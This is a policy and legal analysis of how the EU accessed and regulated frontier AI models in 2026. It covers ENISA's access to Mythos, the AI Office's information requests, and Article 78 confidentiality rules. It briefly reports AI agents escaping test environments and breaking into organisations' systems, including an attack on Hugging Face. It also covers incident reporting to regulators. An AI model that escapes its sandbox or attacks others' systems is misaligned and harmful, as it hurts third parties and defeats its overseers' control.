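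Anthropic probably owed the AI Office a report covering Mythos 5, because it publicly released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model. If Anthropic kept its commitments, the AI Office has the company's own detailed account of roughly what Mythos 5 can do, but no access to the model to check it. ENISA would have access to the model, though perhaps not to the report.

ENISA and the AI Office could help each other. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told the Parliament that ENISA supports DG CONNECT, the AI Office's parent department. But the terms of ENISA's access aren't public, so it is unclear whether ENISA may share its test results with the officials who enforce the AI Act.

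### OpenAI's offer to the EU

OpenAI offered access to the EU more readily. In May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission to offer a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. LaCasse quotes him as saying the idea was to make sure European institutions, utilities and infrastructure were "properly defended". The company also began contacting member states.

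AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before Mythos 5. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA had it within about a week of release at the latest. OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to give an EU body access, but UK AISI tested Astra before its release and so, on the known dates, still had it before ENISA.

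OpenAI's terms are as unclear as Anthropic's. Osborne's letter explains the purpose of the offer, but nobody has published how long ENISA may keep the models, whether it has versions without safeguards, or who may see its results. OpenAI was also about to sell Astra to the public, so giving ENISA Astra was a smaller concession than giving it Mythos 5, which Anthropic has never made generally available.

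### Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI

Anthropic worked closely with UK AISI before withholding Mythos 5.1 from it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model launched. The institute has also published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to similar US organisations for testing. According to ITPro, British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic has not explained its decision. The reasons might be ordinary, such as a short testing period or a small update, but a developer that wants its national government's goodwill might also serve that government first.

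### US limits on foreign access

The US order of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5, including most of the staff at ENISA and UK AISI. The government did not detail its security concern in its letter. Anthropic attributed the order to the Fable 5 jailbreak, while the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reported a connection with China. Neither account describes the order as an attempt to stop European agencies from testing the model.

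The government eased the restrictions in a way that favoured American users. From 26 June, Mythos 5 was again available to "certain trusted partners", as Howard Lutnick called them in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). These partners were American organisations. When the government lifted the remaining controls four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with it on access for Glasswing's international partners. Lutnick also reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Once the controls were lifted, Anthropic was legally free to give ENISA the model, but it had good reason to ask Washington first.

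Bloomberg reports that the restrictions complicated the talks with ENISA and that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved after the government eased the restrictions. US limits therefore explain some of the delay between June and September, but not why EU bodies had no access in April and May, before the order existed. Even after 12 June, Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which would presumably include Mythos Preview.

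Mythos 5.1 fits the same pattern, since US bodies reportedly had access to it and neither UK AISI nor ENISA did. However, no public order or request covers that version. Anthropic may have feared that Lutnick would bring back the licence requirement, or officials may have privately asked it to limit foreign access, but both explanations are conjecture.

### The terms of ENISA's access

Anthropic's offer in late May started what Bloomberg calls months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access. Mediafax, citing the Financial Times, reports that people familiar with the talks said one open issue was how much of the EU's systems Anthropic might see while ENISA used Mythos.

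ENISA might use Mythos to look for weaknesses in the software that runs an EU agency's network. If the model ran on Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers, ENISA would have to send the code there, and the answers might amount to a list of ways to break in. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If Anthropic set a similar rule for Mythos, the EU would have to trust an American company, and indirectly American law, with very sensitive information.

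UK AISI's published tests didn't raise this problem, because the institute built the target networks itself and they contained no real secrets. ENISA could presumably have tested Mythos the same way. But Glasswing's members use the model to protect their own systems, and if ENISA wanted to do that as well as test the model, it needed more complicated terms than an evaluator would. The negotiations may have taken longer partly because they covered both uses.

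The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* suggests other likely disputes, such as whether ENISA could share findings with member states, which is plausible but speculation. It also reports that the parties hadn't settled whether ENISA would get commercial terms. Glasswing members paid $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. At those prices, an attempt that used 100 million tokens, the limit in UK AISI's network simulation, would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. ENISA could surely have paid that for such an important test, so the price probably caused little of the delay.

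Disputed terms are the explanation with the most direct support for the period after the offer, because ENISA confirmed publicly that the conditions were unsettled. Reports of a specific dispute over European systems come from unnamed sources. Whether or how the two sides resolved that dispute isn't public.

### The British head start and European readiness

UK AISI had tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023 and had completed at least 16 model evaluations by April 2026. It also had an agreement with Anthropic, so the company could send it Mythos Preview without first working out who would test the model, how they would protect it or what they would do with the results. This is probably the best explanation for the gap in access in April, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

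The good working relationship between Anthropic and the institute can't explain everything. The Next Web reports that British financial institutions also received access to Mythos before ENISA did, although Mediafax names the British government as the only known recipient outside the United States. If The Next Web is right, Anthropic may have favoured Britain for other reasons, such as Britain's close security ties with Washington. The relationship also evidently did not guarantee the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

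The Decoder argues that Europe's real weakness was the lack of a body able to work with Anthropic at UK AISI's technical level. UK AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and could pay above standard rates, while the AI Office had struggled to hire. LaCasse adds that some of the office's officials reportedly considered it understaffed. But Virkkunen said in June that it employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, and that most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The AI Office was smaller and newer to this work than UK AISI, but it doesn't seem to have been incapable of running a test.

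The evidence is firmer that the EU was not ready to receive the model securely. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU still had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards before ENISA could use Mythos. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that a framework for "secure access" had to come first. Anthropic also set security requirements for other new Glasswing members, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*, so the EU was not a special case.

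White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* covers a July hearing at which Sioli described a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI as "a blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of trusted users. The EU evidently had no settled procedure in the spring, when Anthropic was choosing its first testers. It is less clear how many weeks of delay this caused. ENISA received OpenAI's models with no similar delay reported, but OpenAI may have asked for less security or offered a less sensitive version.

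### Fear of an enforcer

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to an EU agency that can't fine it. As far as is publicly known, it did not give the model to the AI Office, whose findings could lead to a fine. This is what one would expect of a developer that preferred to keep its models away from a regulator. Anthropic had also tested with UK AISI, which can't punish it either.

But other agencies without enforcement powers had no access in April. The BSI, which can't fine Anthropic under the AI Act's rules on models, got only talks. Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI as well. If the company had mainly feared punishment, it could have given either agency access without much risk.

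Anthropic also negotiated ENISA's access with the Commission, which imposes the fines. It made its offer two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began and handed over Mythos 5 afterwards. ENISA advises the Commission department that handles enforcement, so Anthropic was probably not determined to keep the enforcer at a distance, unless the terms strictly limited what ENISA could share.

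A simpler explanation for the choice of ENISA is that Glasswing is a programme for defending computer systems, which is ENISA's job. Members of the European Parliament had also asked for ENISA to get access, and OpenAI gave ENISA access to its models too. Fear of enforcement may still have made Anthropic more cautious about the AI Office, but no public statement from the company or leaked account of the talks supports this.

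The AI Office's new powers may instead have made Anthropic more willing to settle. Regnier warned in May that once those powers took effect, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. ENISA got the model within six weeks of the powers taking effect. The timing fits, but the Commission has not said whether the prospect of a formal demand influenced the agreement, and US limits and the unfinished terms could explain the timing on their own.

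## The AI Office's first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. It asked the developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, and a larger group of companies about copyright and training data. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

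### What the AI Office asked in August

Virkkunen described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI systems, both physically and against hackers. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

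These questions are mostly about how a company works, which is hard to learn by testing its models. An evaluator with access only to a model can't find out whether the developer guards the weights properly or acts on outside warnings.

The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She explained that models are now so advanced that evaluating them requires a great deal of expertise and enough time. A developer that had given its evaluators a few days with a model could therefore see from the same letter that the AI Office expected more.

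The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data on the official form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their duties under Article 55. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, and he describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

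Some developers of advanced models received no safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them over the previous months. A developer could apparently avoid a formal request by talking to the AI Office informally, which is a reason to be open with it before the law requires an answer.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but Virkkunen later confirmed to TVN24 that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. The AI Office can question a Chinese developer even if the developer has no relationship with any European evaluator and does not want one.

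### The date and the number of companies

Mätzler dates the requests to Monday 24 August, which fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because it is three days after her statement. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

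The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies "in two main areas", said its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, whom TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes in Italian. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions. The figure of 30 is therefore almost certainly the total for both, although Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) adds that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

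### May a developer decline to answer?

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term that in some areas of EU law means the recipient doesn't have to reply. The AI Act uses the term this way for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that also developed the underlying model. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can question the provider of such a system by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading information.

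The rules for models make no such distinction. The European Commission's text of Article 91 states that the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request or for giving a bad answer. A developer therefore must answer questions about its model, whatever the letter is called. Regnier also spoke of "simple requests for information", but he was explaining why the Commission had not named the recipients, and he probably meant only that it wasn't accusing anyone.

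Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores both. The Commission may well intend to work this way, but the Act doesn't require a second request.

The Commission would still have a good reason to send a second, clearer letter. Under Article 91, a request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it doesn't have to mention the fine for not answering. A developer that received a "simple" request without that warning could argue that it had misunderstood its position and that its failure to answer was neither intentional nor negligent. The second letter would make that argument very weak.

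If Norvane, the fictional developer, receives the safety questions, the European Commission's implementing regulation lets it ask for more time, provided it gives its reasons before the deadline.

If Norvane answers a question about outside evaluators' access but omits that they had only three days with the model, the Commission can fine it for giving an incomplete answer. If Norvane reports the three days truthfully, the Commission can't fine it for the answer but could use the answer as evidence that Norvane neglected its duty to evaluate the model.

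Norvane could refuse a question it considers unrelated to its duties, but a court might disagree. The request also restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, so Norvane gains little by stalling.

By early November every company that received the safety questions had replied, and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. So the Commission has not had to enforce those requests. Virkkunen did not make clear whether all the companies that received the copyright questions had replied.

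### The November questions about incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes both cases.

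On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent both companies specific questions. Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists about them in Lisbon a few days later. As DN reports, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- which of them had happened in Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

Some reports from October suggest that the AI Office had already asked about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of a Euronews article, links the requests to the two cases and reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. But the summary also quotes Virkkunen as saying that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which matches the general questions of August. The Commission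 had discussed the incidents with both companies by the start of September, but its formal questions about them seem to date from November.

### What the Commission knew

Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office. However, the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was because the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. She added that other developers had had incidents too.

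This is some of the best public evidence of how much developers tell an enforcer, but it supports more than one explanation. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and a promise of leniency wouldn't change that. Virkkunen gave this explanation and did not accuse either company of hiding anything.

The reporting rules may also have left gaps, since the Code of Practice doesn't require incident reports for near misses. If an agent left its test environment but the developer stopped it before it did any harm, officials might have read about the case in a newspaper without having received a report.

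Or the companies may have reported as little as they thought the law allowed. The AI Office could investigate this by comparing the companies' answers to its November questions with their earlier incident reports. If a company's answer lists serious incidents that it knew about in July but never reported, ignorance of the incidents can't be why it didn't report them.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the further question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them. The Commission's access to models before release poses much the same problem.

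The question about which models were involved may therefore have been as much legal as technical. If an agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission can argue that the developer's duties also applied to the tests. If the model was entirely new, the developer could argue that the Act didn't apply yet. The developer might still answer the questions to stay on good terms, but the Commission would find it harder to fine the company for leaving something out.

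### What UK AISI could see

On 4 August 2026, three months before the Commission asked its specific questions, UK AISI published an account of incidents in tests it had run itself.

An institute that runs a test can record every step the agent takes, and it doesn't depend on a company to notice a problem and report it. It can also publish its findings, as far as its agreements with developers allow. But the companies' answers to the AI Office are confidential under the AI Act, so outsiders know only what the Commission asked in November.

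But an institute can report only on its own tests. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's tests, and UK AISI had no power to make OpenAI disclose how often similar incidents had happened in them. The AI Office can ask every developer of a systemic-risk model the same question, including those that have never worked with an institute, and compare the answers. It could still miss incidents that no one at the company noticed.

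The two kinds of information would be more useful together. Suppose an institute runs one of Norvane's agents 1,000 times and the agent leaves its test environment in 10 of them (1%). Norvane has run 20,000 similar tests, so one would expect about 200 incidents. If Norvane reports 15 to the AI Office, either its test environments are much more secure than the institute's or it has overlooked most of the incidents.

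Seeing this requires comparing the institute's 1% with Norvane's 15. The comparison is valid only if the tests are similar, since an agent with fewer safeguards or a harder task may behave quite differently.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

Other people can also report to the AI Office, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what companies choose to write in their answers. In the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office promised to keep the information of people who report to it confidential.

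People who work with a developer can use the whistleblower tool to report possible violations securely. For example, an engineer might have seen an agent break into another company's system and managers decide not to report it. The engineer's report would be more useful to the AI Office than another general question, because officials would know which records to request. If the company then denied the incident, the Commission would have evidence that the answer was false. But the engineer, like the company, can report only incidents that someone has noticed.

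Businesses that build products on another company's model can use a separate channel to complain that the developer has breached Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They might notice that a model behaves differently after an update, or that the documentation leaves out a known weakness.

The general complaint tool is open to everyone, but it covers AI systems, not the models themselves. An organisation that another company's test agent has attacked doesn't clearly fit any of the three channels. It isn't an insider, it may not use the model, and the agent may never have been part of a product. The organisation could presumably write to the AI Office, but a clear route for victims would be useful, because they may discover an attack before the developer does. Victims' reports would also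 help with the cases that Virkkunen said even the companies don't know about.

### Is enforcement too slow?

The main public criticism came in November, in the open letter that Stuart Russell signed with two members of the European Parliament and the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Besides complaining about developers' own declarations, the signatories call for the Commission to follow its requests for information with what Uuk summarises as "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They argue that models gained dangerous cyber-attack abilities during 2026, and that AI systems outside their developers' control attacked European computer systems.

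The AI Office was reasonably quick with its August requests, sending them 22 days after it got the power to do so, in the middle of the Brussels summer break. The timing of its questions about incidents is harder to defend. They came nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face and three months after the powers took effect, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. When developers release new models this quickly, an investigation can easily examine safeguards that the company has already replaced.

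Virkkunen answered in Lisbon that enforcement always begins with requests for information, and that investigations could follow. She has a point, since a court might overturn a fine based on a poor understanding of the facts. The Commission has also been willing to fine American technology companies under other laws. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes.

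In September, the Commission had already partly addressed the reliance on companies' own declarations. etailment, citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission did not want to depend only on developers' statements and was working on its own secure test environments. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The Commission did not say which models it would test there.

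The AI Office may not have enough staff for all this. The whole office had just over 140 people in June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising models alone, according to Christoph.

Insufficient information is grounds for an evaluation, and Virkkunen has said publicly that the Commission lacks the full picture, so it could arguably begin one already. A test in November could show whether the model still tends to break out of test environments and whether the developer's new safeguards work, but it can't establish how many times an agent escaped in July. To find out what happened in the summer, officials need the companies' logs and internal messages, and people who will explain them.

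The Act's rules on models don't let officials go and collect these themselves, but Mondaq points out that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its direct supervision. It could plausibly use those powers to investigate a chatbot or agent that a company sells in Europe, but it is doubtful that they would cover an agent that existed only in the company's own tests.

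### Proceedings up to December 2026

In late November the Commission was still gathering information from developers about the incidents, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined or opened formal proceedings against any developer of a general-purpose model by early December.

On 2 December, the Commission sent more requests for information, to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta, about apps that generate fake nude images of real people. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains that an AI Act ban on such systems took effect that day, but that the Commission sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The requests were not part of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

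The Commission has to open proceedings only if it wants to impose a fine. It can send more questions, evaluate a model or request changes to it without opening them. If it drops proceedings based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, the implementing regulation lets it reopen the case. A developer that gave a false answer in August or November could therefore still face a fine after the Commission had closed its case.

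## Sharing confidential model information with foreign governments

By late 2026 the AI Office had developers' answers to its questions about safety and security, and the model reports that Code of Practice signatories must send it. UK AISI and CAISI had results from tests that the AI Office had not run. Each side could benefit from the other's information, but much of it contains developers' secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act, which governs what the AI Office may do with such secrets, lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries, but neither institute is clearly one.

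### The five paragraphs of Article 78

The Digital Omnibus left Article 78 unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Articles 77 and 95 but none of the articles between them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of Article 78, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 contains the basic duty. It binds the Commission, the national authorities that check AI products, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, in particular to protect:

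- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective application of the Act, for instance during an investigation;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

A model report could easily fall under the first three. The protection of trade secrets has an exception, taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, for cases such as journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. This exception was hardly meant to cover routine exchanges between governments.

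Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers under the Act. This is stricter than Article 91, which lets the Commission request information that is "necessary" to assess compliance. The AI Office therefore shouldn't add a question to a request just because UK AISI wants the answer.

Paragraph 2 also requires authorities to protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and to delete it once they no longer need it. If the AI Office sent a copy abroad, it would have to make sure the recipient did the same.

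Paragraph 3 mostly covers high-risk systems that police, border and asylum authorities use, so it has little bearing on model reports, but it contains a rule that the AI Office could adapt. When such an authority develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or have a copy. The AI Office could similarly let a foreign expert read a report in Brussels without taking it home. The expert would still learn the secrets in the report and would need a legal right to see them.

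Paragraph 4 leaves intact the existing rights and duties of the Commission and the member states to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". It doesn't create a new right to share, so an official who wants to share information has to find that right elsewhere.

Paragraph 5 allows but does not require the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and must comply with international and trade agreements. A confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection must also be in place.

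The European Commission's *Recital 167* describes the purpose of Article 78 as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at EU and national level. It doesn't mention foreign governments, which suggests the lawmakers were thinking mainly of exchanges inside the EU.

### Secrecy rules outside the AI Act

The AI Office's staff are European Commission officials, so Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) also binds them. It forbids them from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, especially information about companies, and continues to apply after they leave their jobs. The Commission's implementing regulation extends this duty to the outside experts who evaluate models.

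In the Bank Austria case of 2006, the EU's General Court set out three conditions for professional secrecy. Only a limited number of people may know the information, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest harmed must objectively deserve protection. A method for training a model would normally meet all three. It is less clear whether a developer deserves protection for the mere fact that its model can attack a power grid, even if disclosure would drive away customers.

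The EU may have to pay damages if it breaches confidentiality. In 1985 the Court of Justice held it liable for half of Stanley Adams's losses. Adams had given the Commission documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, and the Commission had let the company see copies from which it could identify him. The duty of confidentiality therefore protects informants as well as companies.

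However, the EU's regulation on public access to documents (Regulation 1049/2001) lets anyone living in the EU, and any company with its registered office there, ask for documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from others. A journalist could therefore ask for a model report.

The Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine public security or international relations. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

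EU courts have let the Commission presume that documents in its merger files are confidential without examining each one. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to release a drug company's clinical study report, and held that the agency didn't have to apply such a presumption. A developer can't be sure which approach a court would take to model reports. In any case, the Commission couldn't use this regulation to inform UK AISI in confidence, because a document it releases to one applicant is in practice public.

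A third set of rules covers classified information. The Commission can classify a document if disclosing it could harm the interests of the EU or a member state, and a detailed description of how a model attacks infrastructure might qualify. The EU signed agreements on protecting classified information with the United States in 2007 and with the United Kingdom in December 2020, alongside the post-Brexit trade deal. Under both, the recipient must protect the information and get the sender's consent before passing it on or using it for another purpose.

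These agreements don't oblige either side to send anything, and classifying a developer's report doesn't cancel the developer's rights under Article 78 and Article 339. But the agreements aren't restricted to regulators, so the Commission could use them to share information securely with UK AISI or CAISI if it had some other legal ground for sharing.

### One model report, five possible recipients

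Suppose Norvane, the fictional developer, sends the AI Office a report on a new model. Working as an agent, the model broke into a simulated electricity company's network in four of ten attempts. The report includes the testers' prompts, samples of the model's output and a description of a safeguard weakness that Norvane hasn't fully fixed. Norvane has not agreed to let anyone else see the report.

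| Possible recipient | May the AI Office send the full report? |
|---|---|
| A national authority investigating a high-risk AI system | The relevant parts, if it makes a reasoned request |
| A national cybersecurity agency | Perhaps, if the agency helps to apply the AI Act |
| UK AISI | Probably not |
| CAISI | Probably not |
| A foreign ministry that enforces an AI law | Yes, but only under a confidentiality arrangement |

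Member states have the clearest route to this information. Under Article 75(3), a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products, can ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the underlying model, despite making all appropriate efforts. The AI Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. According to Osborne Clarke's text, these authorities can also ask the Commission to use its own powers over a model when they need this for their work.

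This route will matter more in a few years. The rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, and until then national authorities have few reasons to investigate such systems. Whether an agency can use the route also depends on its role. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, might want the report to warn electricity companies, but that isn't an investigation of a high-risk system.

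The AI Office could argue that a cybersecurity agency is helping to apply the AI Act, since the Act is meant to reduce systemic risks, and is therefore also bound by Article 78. That argument seems reasonable if the AI Office asks the agency to help it understand the report. If the agency only wants the report for its own work, sending it a warning without Norvane's technical secrets would be much safer legally.

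### Is an institute a "regulatory authority"?

In ordinary usage, UK AISI isn't a regulatory authority, because it can't make rules, license models or punish developers. The AI Act's list of definitions doesn't include "regulatory authority", so a court would probably look at how the Act uses related terms. Article 77 refers to "public authorities or bodies" that protect fundamental rights, so the lawmakers had a broader term available but didn't use it in Article 78(5).

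The phrase also appears in Article 109 of the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, in a very similar sentence. The EU's foreign counterparts in that field are usually agencies that approve or supervise products. EU legislators may simply have copied the phrase into the AI Act without considering that most foreign bodies able to test advanced AI models would not be regulators.

The Commission could use this history to argue for a broader reading. The condition might be meant to keep secrets within responsible public bodies, and UK AISI can protect a secret whether or not it can issue fines. Excluding it would prevent the AI Office from consulting one of the most experienced government testers. But a developer would reply that exceptions to a duty of secrecy should be narrow, and the wording supports the narrower reading.

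Even if the Commission won that argument, it would still need a confidentiality arrangement with Britain. British law could probably protect the information. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it, but the act exempts confidential information obtained from another state or an international organisation.

In May 2024, DG CONNECT, the Commission department that houses the AI Office, signed an arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It supports enforcement of EU and UK laws on online platforms, and the two bodies plan joint training, expert dialogues and studies.

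Ofcom is clearly a regulatory authority, but it doesn't supervise advanced AI models as the AI Office does. The Commission would have trouble showing that it was necessary to send Ofcom a model report, particularly if Ofcom's only role was to pass it to UK AISI.

CAISI faces the same difficulty. Its parent, the US Department of Commerce, is a regulator in at least one respect, since it enforces export controls and used them against Anthropic in June 2026. The Commission could perhaps share information with the department for purposes related to those controls. But treating CAISI itself as a regulator for that reason would be hard to justify, because its agreements with developers are voluntary.

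A ministry that enforces an AI law fits the wording much better. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, for example, can investigate developers and order them to correct breaches. The Commission could share Norvane's report with the ministry where necessary if the two had a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The ministry also oversees South Korea's AI safety institute and might ask the institute's scientists to analyse the report, if the arrangement allowed it. The Korean institute might therefore see a report that UK AISI could not, because the ministry that oversees it has enforcement powers.

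British experts could see the report without any exchange between governments if the Commission appointed them as independent experts to evaluate Norvane's model. Commission rules would bind them to Article 78, and the Commission would have to check their security protocols before appointing them. But they would be working for the Commission and couldn't report Norvane's secrets to the British government.

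### Consent, summaries and redactions

Norvane could solve most of the problem by agreeing to let the AI Office share the report. Secrecy mainly protects the developer, which can waive that protection. If it does, the recipient doesn't need to be a regulatory authority. But Norvane can't waive secrecy for other parties, and the report might contain an outside evaluator's methods or details of a customer's network. The Commission would also have to consider security, since each copy of the prompts could help someone attack a real network.

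Norvane could also send the report to UK AISI directly, because Article 78 doesn't prevent a company from sharing its own information. The main advantage of going through the AI Office is that both governments would know they had the same report. A developer that tells them different things would probably refuse to let the AI Office share its report.

Without the company's consent, the AI Office might still send a foreign government a summary. It could write that a model recently released in Europe had broken into a simulated electricity network in four of ten attempts, and that utilities should check their defences, while leaving out the prompts and the weakness in the safeguards. But if only one company had released a model that month, readers would know which one it was, and a summary that contains or reveals a secret is still confidential.

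The AI Office would have to decide whether the remaining information deserves protection. Disclosing the four successes in ten would presumably embarrass Norvane, but avoiding embarrassment is a weaker interest than protecting a trade secret. If the danger was serious and immediate, the Commission would have a good case for issuing a warning. Article 78(4) confirms that the duty of confidentiality doesn't remove the Commission's existing right to issue warnings.

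Redaction makes the report much less useful to UK AISI. Without the prompts, it can't repeat Norvane's test, and without the description of the weakness, it can't check whether the repair works. It would still know that it should test the model for attacks on electricity networks, and could then ask Norvane for access.

If the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can require Norvane to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a copy of the documents with the secrets removed. Under the European Commission regulation, information that the company fails to mark may lose its protection. If the Commission disputes a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must normally give the company a week to object. The redacted copy could later be useful for sharing with foreign governments. Outside such proceedings, the AI Office would have to prepare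 its own summary or ask Norvane for one.

### What the institutes can tell the AI Office

The AI Office can read anything UK AISI and CAISI publish, such as UK AISI's results on Mythos Preview. Unpublished results are harder to share, and they often matter most while a developer is still fixing a model.

The main limit on what UK AISI can share is probably its agreement with each developer. English law also protects information that someone receives in confidence, even without a contract. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to make damaging disclosures about matters such as defence and security without lawful authority. The government can authorise an exchange with the EU, but UK AISI would still have to keep its promises to the developer.

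American officials face a stricter rule on business information. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be removed from their job. A scientist at CAISI would therefore want clear permission before sending a developer's test results to a colleague in Brussels. The developer's consent or a law allowing the exchange would help.

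If the results were classified, the US government could send them under the 2007 agreement, provided the recipients in Brussels had the right clearances. It could also refuse, which seems more likely than it did in 2024 because formal EU-US talks on AI are in decline and CAISI has instructions to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

The institutes also have reason to worry that a developer will find out they informed an enforcer. Suppose UK AISI tells the AI Office that Norvane's safeguards failed in a private test, and the Commission then proposes a fine. Norvane's lawyers could read UK AISI's results, as they could any document volunteered to the Commission. Norvane would learn that a test it had allowed in order to improve its model had helped the Commission to punish it.

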